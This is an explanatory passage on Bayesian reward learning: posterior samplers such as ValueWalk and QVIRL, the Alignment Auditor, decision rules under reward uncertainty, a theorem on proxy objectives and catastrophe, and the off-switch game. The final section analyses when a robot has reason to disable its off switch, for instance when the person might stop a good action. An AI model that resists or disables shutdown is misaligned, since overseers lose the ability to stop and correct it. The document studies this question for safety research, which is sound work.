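Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot guesses that cooking tonight is worth 100 to the owner and washing tonight is worth 90, assuming the best choice every evening after that. The reward for cooking must then be 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10, and the reward for washing must be 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. These are the rewards under R_c, and the robot found them without planning.

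Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) built a sampler called ValueWalk on this idea in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, uses them to compute the likelihood, and derives the rewards from them to compute the prior probability. Because every step is differentiable, the sampler can use the slope of the posterior to propose distant points that are still probable. The table gives the seconds each method needed for the equivalent of one independent sample.

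| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with slope-based proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, better proposals make PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours on standard control tasks. On the nine-state grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors.

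### Why one estimated policy gives too little variance

*Variational inference* is faster than sampling. It adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to match the posterior as closely as possible. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, uses this approach and took 1 to 5 minutes on the same control tasks. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and a second outputs a single estimate of the Q-values. The training objective favors three things: Q-values that explain the demonstrations, a reward distribution close to the prior, and a reward distribution that gives high density to the rewards implied by the Q-values. A constant λ sets the weight of the third term.

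The Q-values determine the rewards exactly, so all uncertainty about the rewards is uncertainty about the Q-values. Keeping a single estimate of the Q-values therefore discards the uncertainty that the method is supposed to measure. Any variance that AVRIL still reports depends on how tightly λ ties the two networks together. For example, if a single reward has prior variance 1 and the Q-values imply a reward equal to the prior mean, the training objective is highest when the posterior variance is 1 − λ, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

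Bajgar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 2026 when they ran a version of AVRIL on a nine-state grid. With λ = 0.1, the posterior stayed close to the prior. With λ = 0.2, the posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where exact sampling gave between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states.

### Q-based Variational IRL

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published their own method, *Q-based Variational IRL* (QVIRL). It also uses variational inference, but represents uncertainty about the Q-values with a joint Gaussian distribution. A neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of each Q-value, plus a short list of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with the others. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change a Boltzmann-rational person's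 choices. The owner's dinners fit values of 100 and 90 just as well as 50 and 40, so the robot should be unsure of both values but fairly sure of the gap between them.

The Bellman step contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which calculates the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables, treats the result as Gaussian, and repeats this with the next action. If a state has two actions with independent Q-values of mean 0 and variance 1, the larger Q-value has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A shortcut is to use only the action with the highest mean, but here that would give a mean of 0 and so overestimate the reward for reaching that state.

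The likelihood also needs an approximation, because the robot has to average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL approximates the average by shrinking the gap between two Q-values when the gap is uncertain. With β = 0.2 and a gap of exactly 10, the owner cooks with probability 0.881. If the gap has a standard deviation of 10, the approximation lowers this to 0.793.

Training then minimises

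L = −Σ log p(a|s) + KL(q_R ‖ p_R),

where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions, q_R is the approximate posterior over rewards, p_R is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual variational objective averages the logarithm of the likelihood, and the exact posterior optimises it. QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average instead, which penalises uncertainty less. In the cook-or-wash example, one evening of cooking would then raise the probability of R_c from 0.5 to about 0.75 instead of 0.881.

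In the main test, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Average distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Return of the learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

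QVIRL's intervals were about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's missed nearly half the true rewards. QVIRL's risk-averse policies fell further behind ValueWalk's, which suggests QVIRL represents unlikely rewards less accurately. The test was also favourable because the learner was given the true β and a prior that matched the distribution used to generate the rewards, a Gaussian centred on −1 for each state.

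The larger tasks used priors that give similar situations similar rewards. The prior's standard deviation started at 50 for Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and at 1 for a highway driving task. Bajgar and colleagues chose these values to match the rough size of the true rewards, which a designer might not know, and training then adjusted them. In both tasks, QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrated landings or 3 demonstrated drives. QVIRL also needs a weight on the KL term in these tasks, so the width of its posterior again depends partly on a number the designer picks.

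QVIRL learned to play two Atari games from the screen images of 20 recorded games. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. Both gaps are within the margin of error. QVIRL also predicted the expert's actions in unseen games much better than IQ-Learn did. These games had no reference posterior, so the results support QVIRL's policies and predictions but don't test its uncertainty about the rewards.

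A cruder approach is to train several reward models and treat each as one hypothesis. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a weighted set of such models to score the steps of a language model's reasoning, because the exact average over reward hypotheses is intractable. The models' disagreement serves as an estimate of posterior uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the models share.

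### Inferring a language model's objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They represent a text o by features φ(o), the average of a model's internal states, and assume that the text's reward is a weighted sum, θ·φ(o). The prior on the weights θ is a Gaussian with mean zero, so it favours no feature and no direction. The evidence is pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from an "expert" model and one from a baseline. The likelihood is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, and the expert's text always counts as preferred.

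Bou and colleagues trained their own expert models against a toxicity classifier, so they knew the reward they were trying to recover. The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings. The audit has three stages.

The first stage computes the posterior. For Llama-3.1-8B, the inferred reward preferred the expert's text in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. On a second task, helpfulness, the figures were 72.9% and 72.5%. The calibration results for the pairs are hard to interpret because the smaller model's reported average squared error, 0.053, is too low for its accuracy. Each wrong prediction contributes at least 0.25, so being wrong on 24.8% of pairs implies an average of at least 0.062. The reported accuracy and error therefore can't describe the same probabilities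 on the same pairs.

In the second stage, Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use each posterior as the next prior. They track the logarithm of the posterior's volume, which was −897 after five rounds versus −196 for a single round. They interpret this as a large reduction in ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so a difference must come from the amount of data or from the approximation.

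The approximation is likely to cause false confidence because it treats the weights as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If each weight has prior variance 1 and the data contribute a precision of 99, the exact posterior variance of each weight is about 0.5. The independent approximation gives 0.01, which makes the learner nearly certain about the difference even though the data provide no evidence about it.

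The second stage also uses the variance of the reward to flag unusual texts. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this variance ranked an affected output above a clean one 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for a toxicity classifier's score. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula. The variance is a weighted sum of squared features, and the features are centred on the training data, so distant texts would have larger variances even under the prior.

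The third stage retrains the baseline model with the posterior mean as its reward. The reward from the first round led the model to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". The rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did.

This is good evidence that the method can recover a usable version of a known training reward. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model has a single objective, or what that objective would be. The method compares two models, so any tendency they share cancels out. It also considers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features.

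### Acting with 10^400 possible goals

*AssistanceZero* describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft but can't see the plan. Each of the building area's 1,100 locations can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are over 10^400 possible goals. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

The assistant uses a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, the probability of each of the ten block types at each location. This takes only 11,000 numbers, and the assistant doesn't have to store a probability for every possible house. These numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because the total reward is a sum over blocks. A block with probability p of being correct has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1. Other parts of the network predict the person's next action, suggest moves for the assistant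 and estimate how well the game will go. The assistant uses these predictions to plan with a tree search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

The network learns from simulated games to give high probability to the true plan. The best possible predictor by that standard is the posterior, so nobody has to write down a prior or apply Bayes' rule. The training houses serve as the prior, and the simulated person as the behaviour model.

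The choice of simulated person therefore matters a great deal. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models with the recordings. A model trained by reinforcement learning to be noisily optimal, similar to Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It completed 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for people.

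PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on it from the same noisy reward. Its best version built 7% of the house. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158. The next table compares training methods using the piKL model of the person.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
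|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero's help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when working alone. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, partly because people would find it hard to rate a single step left or right. Helpfulness tests the assistant's beliefs only indirectly, since good planning can make up for poor probabilities.

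### Checking a posterior

One way to test a reported posterior without knowing the true reward function is to rerun the inference with a different prior. Robots that start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 on R_c both exceed 0.999 after five evenings of cooking, so the evidence has settled that question. The cooking doesn't change their odds on leaving the oven on overnight, so those odds still come from the prior.

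The behaviour model needs the same check. Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with wrong values of β and found that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, underestimating it gave the best results.

If a designer can simulate people with known rewards, coverage is a stronger test. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time, as QVIRL's did. But if the simulated rewards are drawn from the prior, the prior's own intervals pass too, so passing doesn't show that the learner has learned anything. The designer should also check that the posterior intervals are narrower than the prior's, and repeat the test with rewards and behaviour that violate the learner's assumptions.

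It also helps to look for directions in which the posterior is the same as the prior. In the example of two features that rise and fall together, the variance of the difference between the weights stays at its prior value of 2, even though the variance of each weight falls from 1 to about 0.5. A reader who examines the weights one at a time will miss this, and the independent approximation can't show it. ValueWalk's samples showed a similar dependence between rewards on the nine-state grid. The reward at the goal could be negative, but only if other rewards were negative too, because the expert might have gone there to escape them.

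Finally, the designer can test the inferred reward in a new environment. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li et al., 2023) measures the return that an agent loses by optimising a sampled reward function instead of the true one. This loss can be small where the learner trained and large elsewhere. On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's average reward function correctly gave the highest reward to one corner but had errors in other states. An agent using it would still head for the right corner, but if something blocked that corner, the errors could determine where the agent went.

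### What consistency proofs promise

Mandyam and colleagues also gave the first proof that a Bayesian IRL method is *consistent*, meaning that its posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Their method avoids planning by estimating the likelihood from earlier tasks with known reward functions. It looks at how often experts with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states. As the data from both the earlier tasks and the new one grow without limit, the posterior probability of the set

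{R : ‖p(·|R) − p(·|R*)‖ < ε}

approaches 1 for every ε above 0. Here R* is the true reward function and p(·|R) is the behaviour that R predicts, so the set contains every reward function whose predictions are nearly the same as the truth's.

The proof requires a prior that gives positive probability to reward functions whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of the true reward function. A trivial prior fails this condition if its reward function predicts different behaviour from the true one. The candidate set must also be bounded, which excludes the improper flat prior, and the earlier tasks must cover the range of possible rewards. Even under these conditions, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

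Convergence to a class of equivalent reward functions also doesn't determine the probabilities within that class. The household robot can become almost certain that its owner wants cooking, as the theorem requires, while its odds on the overnight oven remain the same as in its prior.

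## Acting on an uncertain reward function

A posterior gives a probability for each reward function, but the robot still needs a rule for choosing an action based on those probabilities. Suppose the household robot has seen its owner cook once, so R_c has probability 0.881. It has to start work before the owner gets home, so it can't ask. As before, cooking is worth 10 under R_c and 0 under R_w, washing is worth 0 under R_c and 10 under R_w, and doing half of each job is worth 6 under both.

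### Five decision rules

In the table, V^π(R) is the value of policy π under reward function R, E is an average over the posterior, and R_MAP is the most probable reward function. The numbers are the three actions' scores under each rule.

| Rule | What the robot maximises | Cook | Wash | Half of each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | E[V^π(R)] | 8.81 | 1.19 | 6 | Cook |
| Most probable reward | V^π(R_MAP) | 10 | 0 | 6 | Cook |
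| One random draw | V^π(R′), with R′ drawn from the posterior | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 6 | Cook (88.1%) or wash (11.9%) |
| Worst case | min V^π(R) over the candidates | 0 | 0 | 6 | Half of each |
| Worst fifth | the average of V^π(R) over the worst 20% of the posterior | 4.0 | 0 | 6 | Half of each |

The mean rule gives the highest expected reward by definition. Under this rule, the robot acts as if it were certain of the mean reward and accepts a 12% chance of earning nothing.

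Following the most probable reward function gives the same answer here, but it ignores the rest of the posterior. In the overnight oven example, R_on is three times as likely as R_off, so this rule leaves the oven on, even though the mean reward for doing so is −6.75. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), Bayesian IRL methods usually optimise either the mean or the most probable reward. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Brown, Cui and Niekum follow the most probable reward function but use the whole posterior to decide where to ask for more demonstrations.

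Acting on one reward function drawn at random is called *Thompson sampling*. The robot's expected reward would be 10 × (0.881² + 0.119²) = 7.90, which is 0.91 less than under the mean rule. It would never do half of each job, because neither candidate reward function ranks that option first. The rule is useful when an agent can see how well each attempt turns out, because the agent keeps trying every plausible option. A value learner rarely sees the true reward, so it often gives up expected reward without finding out how well the attempt turned out.

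The worst-case rule uses the posterior only to decide which candidates are possible. Even after a hundred evenings of cooking, R_w has positive probability, so the robot still does half of each job.

The average over the worst outcomes is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For cooking, the worst fifth of the posterior consists of the 0.119 probability that the robot earns 0 and 0.081 of the probability that it earns 10, so the average is 0.81 / 0.2, or about 4.0. After a second evening of cooking, the average rises to 9.1 and the robot cooks. The rule becomes more cautious as the tail shrinks, going from the mean rule at 100% to the worst-case rule in the limit of zero. At p = 0.881, the robot cooks if the tail is larger than about 30%.

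Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula for CVaR that also works for discrete posteriors:

CVaR_α[X] = max_σ (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)).

Here α is 1 minus the size of the tail. For cooking with α = 0.8, the best σ is 10, which gives 10 − 1.19/0.2, the same 4.0 as before. They then maximise a blend of the two rules,

λE[V^π(R)] + (1 − λ)CVaR_α[V^π(R)],

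where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. In the household example, the robot cooks if λ is above about 0.41.

Brown and colleagues chose CVaR over *value at risk*, the level that the reward reaches or exceeds with probability α. For cooking, the value at risk at α = 0.8 is 10, and it would still be 10 if R_w gave −1,000 to cooking, because it doesn't depend on how low the rewards in the tail are. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on every large problem. The best policy for the blend can be found by linear programming, and they solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

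In one of their tests, a factory can replace a part or wait, and waiting loses little reward on average but occasionally loses a great deal. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set α to 0.99. The mean rule never replaced the part. Pure CVaR always replaced it in the last of four stages of wear, and sometimes in the two before that. Blends of the two greatly improved the worst outcomes for a small loss in average reward.

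### Treating a written reward as evidence

The best-known use of a cautious rule in value learning starts from a reward function the designer has written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may later drive into lava.

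Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w is the list of true weights on each feature of the terrain and w̃ is the list that the designer wrote, then

P(w̃|w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature along the robot's path when it optimises w̃ on the training map. The training map has no lava, so the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the likelihood. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, however competent the designer was.

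Turning this into a posterior takes a lot of computation, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over every reward the designer might have written, and each of those rewards requires planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they used only a sample of those rewards. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under w̃, then runs ordinary IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

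The experiments used grid maps with 5% lava in the test environment and none in training. In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the hardest conditions, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no feature for lava. In each case, the robot that treated the designer's reward as evidence entered lava less often than the robot that took it literally. All methods did much worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

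If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric about zero, its mean is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean reward treats lava as neutral. Because the posterior alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew reward functions from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them. The robot then avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

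They also had to decide whether to find the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose the household robot plans to cook tonight and wash tomorrow. This plan earns 10 under either candidate, so its worst case over the whole path is 10. Taking the worst case separately each evening gives 0 + 0 = 0. The per-step method is more pessimistic than any single reward function could justify, but it worked better in their tests. They suggest this is because it needs a sample to give a low reward to only one type of terrain, whereas the whole-path method needs a single sample that gives a low reward to all of them.

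Later work mostly tried to get more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them in one posterior. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a written reward reveals only which behaviour the designer considers best. In their example, Alice tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and forgets that she dislikes overnight flights. Her reward doesn't show whether she would prefer a $6 overnight flight or an $8 daytime one. In their method, she chooses between a reward function that would book the overnight flight and one that would book the daytime flight. With simulated designers and a million candidate reward functions, their method led to better choices in new environments than the original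 method, despite planning with the mean reward.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021), the robot looks for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer during development. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot repeats the questions as it meets new features, and plans cautiously in the meantime.

One of the two planners that Liampas tested subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a new action is worth 6 under R_c and 100 under R_w. It is at least as good as the half-of-each action under both reward functions, but its variance at p = 0.881 is 926. With a multiplier of 0.3, it scores −261, so the robot rejects it. Neither the worst-case rule nor CVaR would score such an action below the half-of-each action.

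### Why cautious rules need a reference point

No record of dinners can show whether the designer has added a constant to every reward in R_w, and the constant doesn't change which action the mean rule picks. If the designer adds 20, every action's mean rises by 0.119 × 20 = 2.38. But the worst case becomes 10 for cooking, 0 for washing and 6 for half of each, so the cautious robot cooks. If the designer subtracts 20, the worst cases are −20, −10 and −14, and the robot washes. The cautious robot can therefore choose any of the three actions, depending on where the designer arbitrarily sets the zero of R_w.

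The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* makes this point and suggests measuring each candidate's rewards from a common reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references and found that the robot's average behaviour on the training map worked best. When unsure, a robot with this reference falls back on what it did in training.

The robot can also compare each policy with the best one available under each candidate reward function, and choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Cooking and washing could each lose 10 by this measure, while doing half of each loses 4 under either candidate. The robot therefore does half of each, whatever constants the designer adds to the candidates.

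Brown and colleagues also use the demonstration as a reference. If the demonstration is an evening of cooking, cooking scores 0 under both candidates, while half of each scores −4 under R_c, so the cautious robot copies its owner. They tested this on a grid of white and red squares, where the demonstrator had kept to the white ones. With the demonstration as the reference, pure CVaR with α = 0.95 avoided red entirely. With the same posterior and the same α but no reference, it took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might also have negative reward and a shorter path limits that risk.

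### When the objective carries no information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent fully optimises a poor proxy for the true reward function r*. The agent knows exactly how its environment works but does not know r*. It receives a fixed proxy reward function r̂, which scores outcomes rather than actions, and picks the policy that maximises it.

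The quality of the proxy r̂ is measured by its *mutual information* with the true reward r*, the average amount by which learning r̂ reduces the entropy of r*. In the household example, one evening of the owner's behaviour reduces the entropy of the robot's belief about r* from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so it carries 0.47 bits of information. A proxy built from a designer's k-bit description of the true reward can carry at most k bits of information about it, so the mutual information is a lower limit on how many bits the designer has to communicate.

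Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* is independent of both the environment and the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm because it leaves the world roughly as it was. An *uninformed objective* is a reward function that carries no information about the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained network that assigns scores to camera images. A highly capable robot that maximised it might rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored well. The value of the best uninformed policy is V₀, and the value of optimising the best uninformed objective is V̄. Marklund and colleagues study settings where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher, and they call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between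 the two.

The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry to keep the agent's value at or above V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables with these probabilities of "yes". σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the best uninformed objective. The KL term is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may be impossible, so the proxy must also rank enough alternatives.

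In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues analyse, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and σ̄ drops out. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent must be safe at least half the time, and any given outcome is possible in one environment in a million. The KL term is then 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. They expect realistic figures to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, specifying an outcome in full can take much more information than picking out a safe one, especially if safe outcomes are common.

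The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good reveals nothing about an almost identical one. This is unrealistic because all reward learning depends on generalising. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into known groups with the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments, so a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. That seems right for narrow groups. But a broad group, such as all futures in which nobody tampers with the safety settings, probably contains something the agent can achieve in almost any environment, so the factor 1/p would be close to 1.

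The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are possible, which is doubtful too, because people partly learn to want what they can get. It takes the gap between V₀ and V̄ as given. The theorem is a strong reason to think that a little feedback can't make a fixed objective safe for an unlimited optimiser if rewards generalise poorly, but how well they generalise is the main open question.

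An agent that averages over a symmetric flat prior knows no more about the true reward than an agent with a random objective, but it is indifferent between outcomes, while the other agent pursues one outcome as hard as it can. Indifference is safe only if the agent breaks ties safely. The theorem also covers a constant reward function, for which Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties by choosing whichever outcome comes first in a fixed list. Under their conditions, this is as bad on average as pursuing a random objective. If the agent instead breaks ties by doing nothing, it stays near V₀.

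Averaging over an informed posterior doesn't avoid the theorem. The proof starts with proxies that equal the expected true reward given the proxy, and a Bayesian learner's mean reward has the same property. The learner can still fail because it fixes its mean reward before it learns about the environment. By assumption, default behaviour leads to better results than most things a capable agent could do, so the environment contains evidence about the true reward. An agent with a correct joint prior over the reward and the environment would use that evidence. It would expect at least V₀, since it could always choose the best uninformed policy. Treating the reward and the environment as independent is the same mistake that gave the household robot the wrong value for cooking on a stove that might be broken.

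Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker optimiser, which is penalised for departing from the best uninformed policies, can do better than V₀. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent beats V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

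### How much to guard against

The main objection to caution is that it can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Under the worst-case rule, the cause is often a reward function with very low probability. Suppose a third reward function, with a probability of one in a million, gives −100 to doing half of each job and 0 to the other two options. The worst case for doing half of each falls from 6 to −100, so the robot abandons that option. The average over the worst fifth falls by only 0.0005.

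Worst-case planning conflicts with Cromwell's rule, because any reward function that the designer keeps possible, however improbable, can rule out a plan. Planning for the worst of a finite sample, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, avoids this only when the sample happens to miss the extreme reward functions. A faster computer then makes the robot more cautious if it is used to draw more samples. If the weight on lava has a standard normal distribution, the lowest of 10 samples is about −1.5 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.2.

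Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when they estimated how much a learned policy might lose relative to the best one. A bound that allowed any reward function of a fixed size was loose because it depended on rewards that were very unlikely given the demonstrations. They got tighter bounds by sampling reward functions from the posterior and reporting a high percentile of the loss.

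A designer can instead limit the set of reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward whose correlation with the written one is r, measured over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. They show that planning for the worst of these amounts to maximising

r E_π[R̃] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E_π[R̃]²),

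where R̃ is the written reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. The less the designer trusts the written reward, the more the agent pays for unfamiliar behaviour.

Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the penalty is unlimited. If the household robot used its owner's behaviour as the reference, it would never do half of each job, because the owner never does. Yet the worst-case rule chose to do half of each job when the only candidates were R_c and R_w.

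Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model trained on a learned reward. It had better worst-case scores than an earlier method with a similar penalty, and its true rewards were competitive. But these scores exclude runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited, where the loss could be greatest. A version restricted to rewards built from known features did best when the true reward used those features, but did less well when it used others. The designer must also choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They searched over several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

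Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the feasible set itself. They assume no probabilities and choose the action, policy or estimate x that minimises the largest possible loss L:

min_x max_R L(R,x), with R in the feasible set.

For the overnight oven, the feasible set contains R_on and R_off. Leaving the oven on could lose 30, and turning it off could lose at most 1, so the robot turns it off. The mean rule gave different answers for priors of 3:1 and 99:1, but the robust rule gives the same answer for both. The best argument for the robust rule is that it doesn't depend on prior weights that the evidence can't correct. It still depends on which candidates the designer included and on the limits placed on their rewards.

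In an example of the method, Alice assigns different values to passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road, and the learner estimates how much she prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be off by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the feasible set could be off by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred, and a single estimate without the range would have hidden this.

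Their algorithm finds the two ends of the range using data and computation that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. But this guarantee covers only comparing two policies, and only with certain kinds of feedback. For other tasks, the minimax problem may be hard to solve. Even an exact solution may leave a larger possible loss than the designer can accept. Lazzati and Metelli say the designer can then either collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

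## Deciding when to ask or defer as uncertainty shrinks

The rules in the previous section pick an action for a robot that has to decide alone. If the owner is at home, the robot can instead propose an action and let the owner stop it. Whether it should depends on how much it still has to learn and how much it can trust the owner's answer.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and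 wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]).

The first term in the minimum is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm it would risk by acting without asking. Neither can be negative, so deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since the person's decision reveals whether U is positive.

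Suppose the household robot could make a stew that takes all evening and leaves no time or clean water for the washing. The stew is worth 10 under R_c and −10 under R_w. If R_c has probability p, making the stew without asking is worth 20p − 10, and letting the owner decide is worth 10p. At p = 0.7, these values are 4 and 7. The difference of 3 comes from the 30% chance of avoiding a loss of 10.

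Under a trivial prior, the difference is zero. A robot that is certain of R_c expects 10 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to disable or preserve the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that even this indifference holds only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person might stop a good action, the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch.

The result also requires the person's choice to depend on U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whatever U was, waiting for it would be worth only a fraction of E[U], which never exceeds max(E[U], 0). The robot therefore needs a model of human behaviour in which people have a reason for stopping it.

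### How reliable the person has to be

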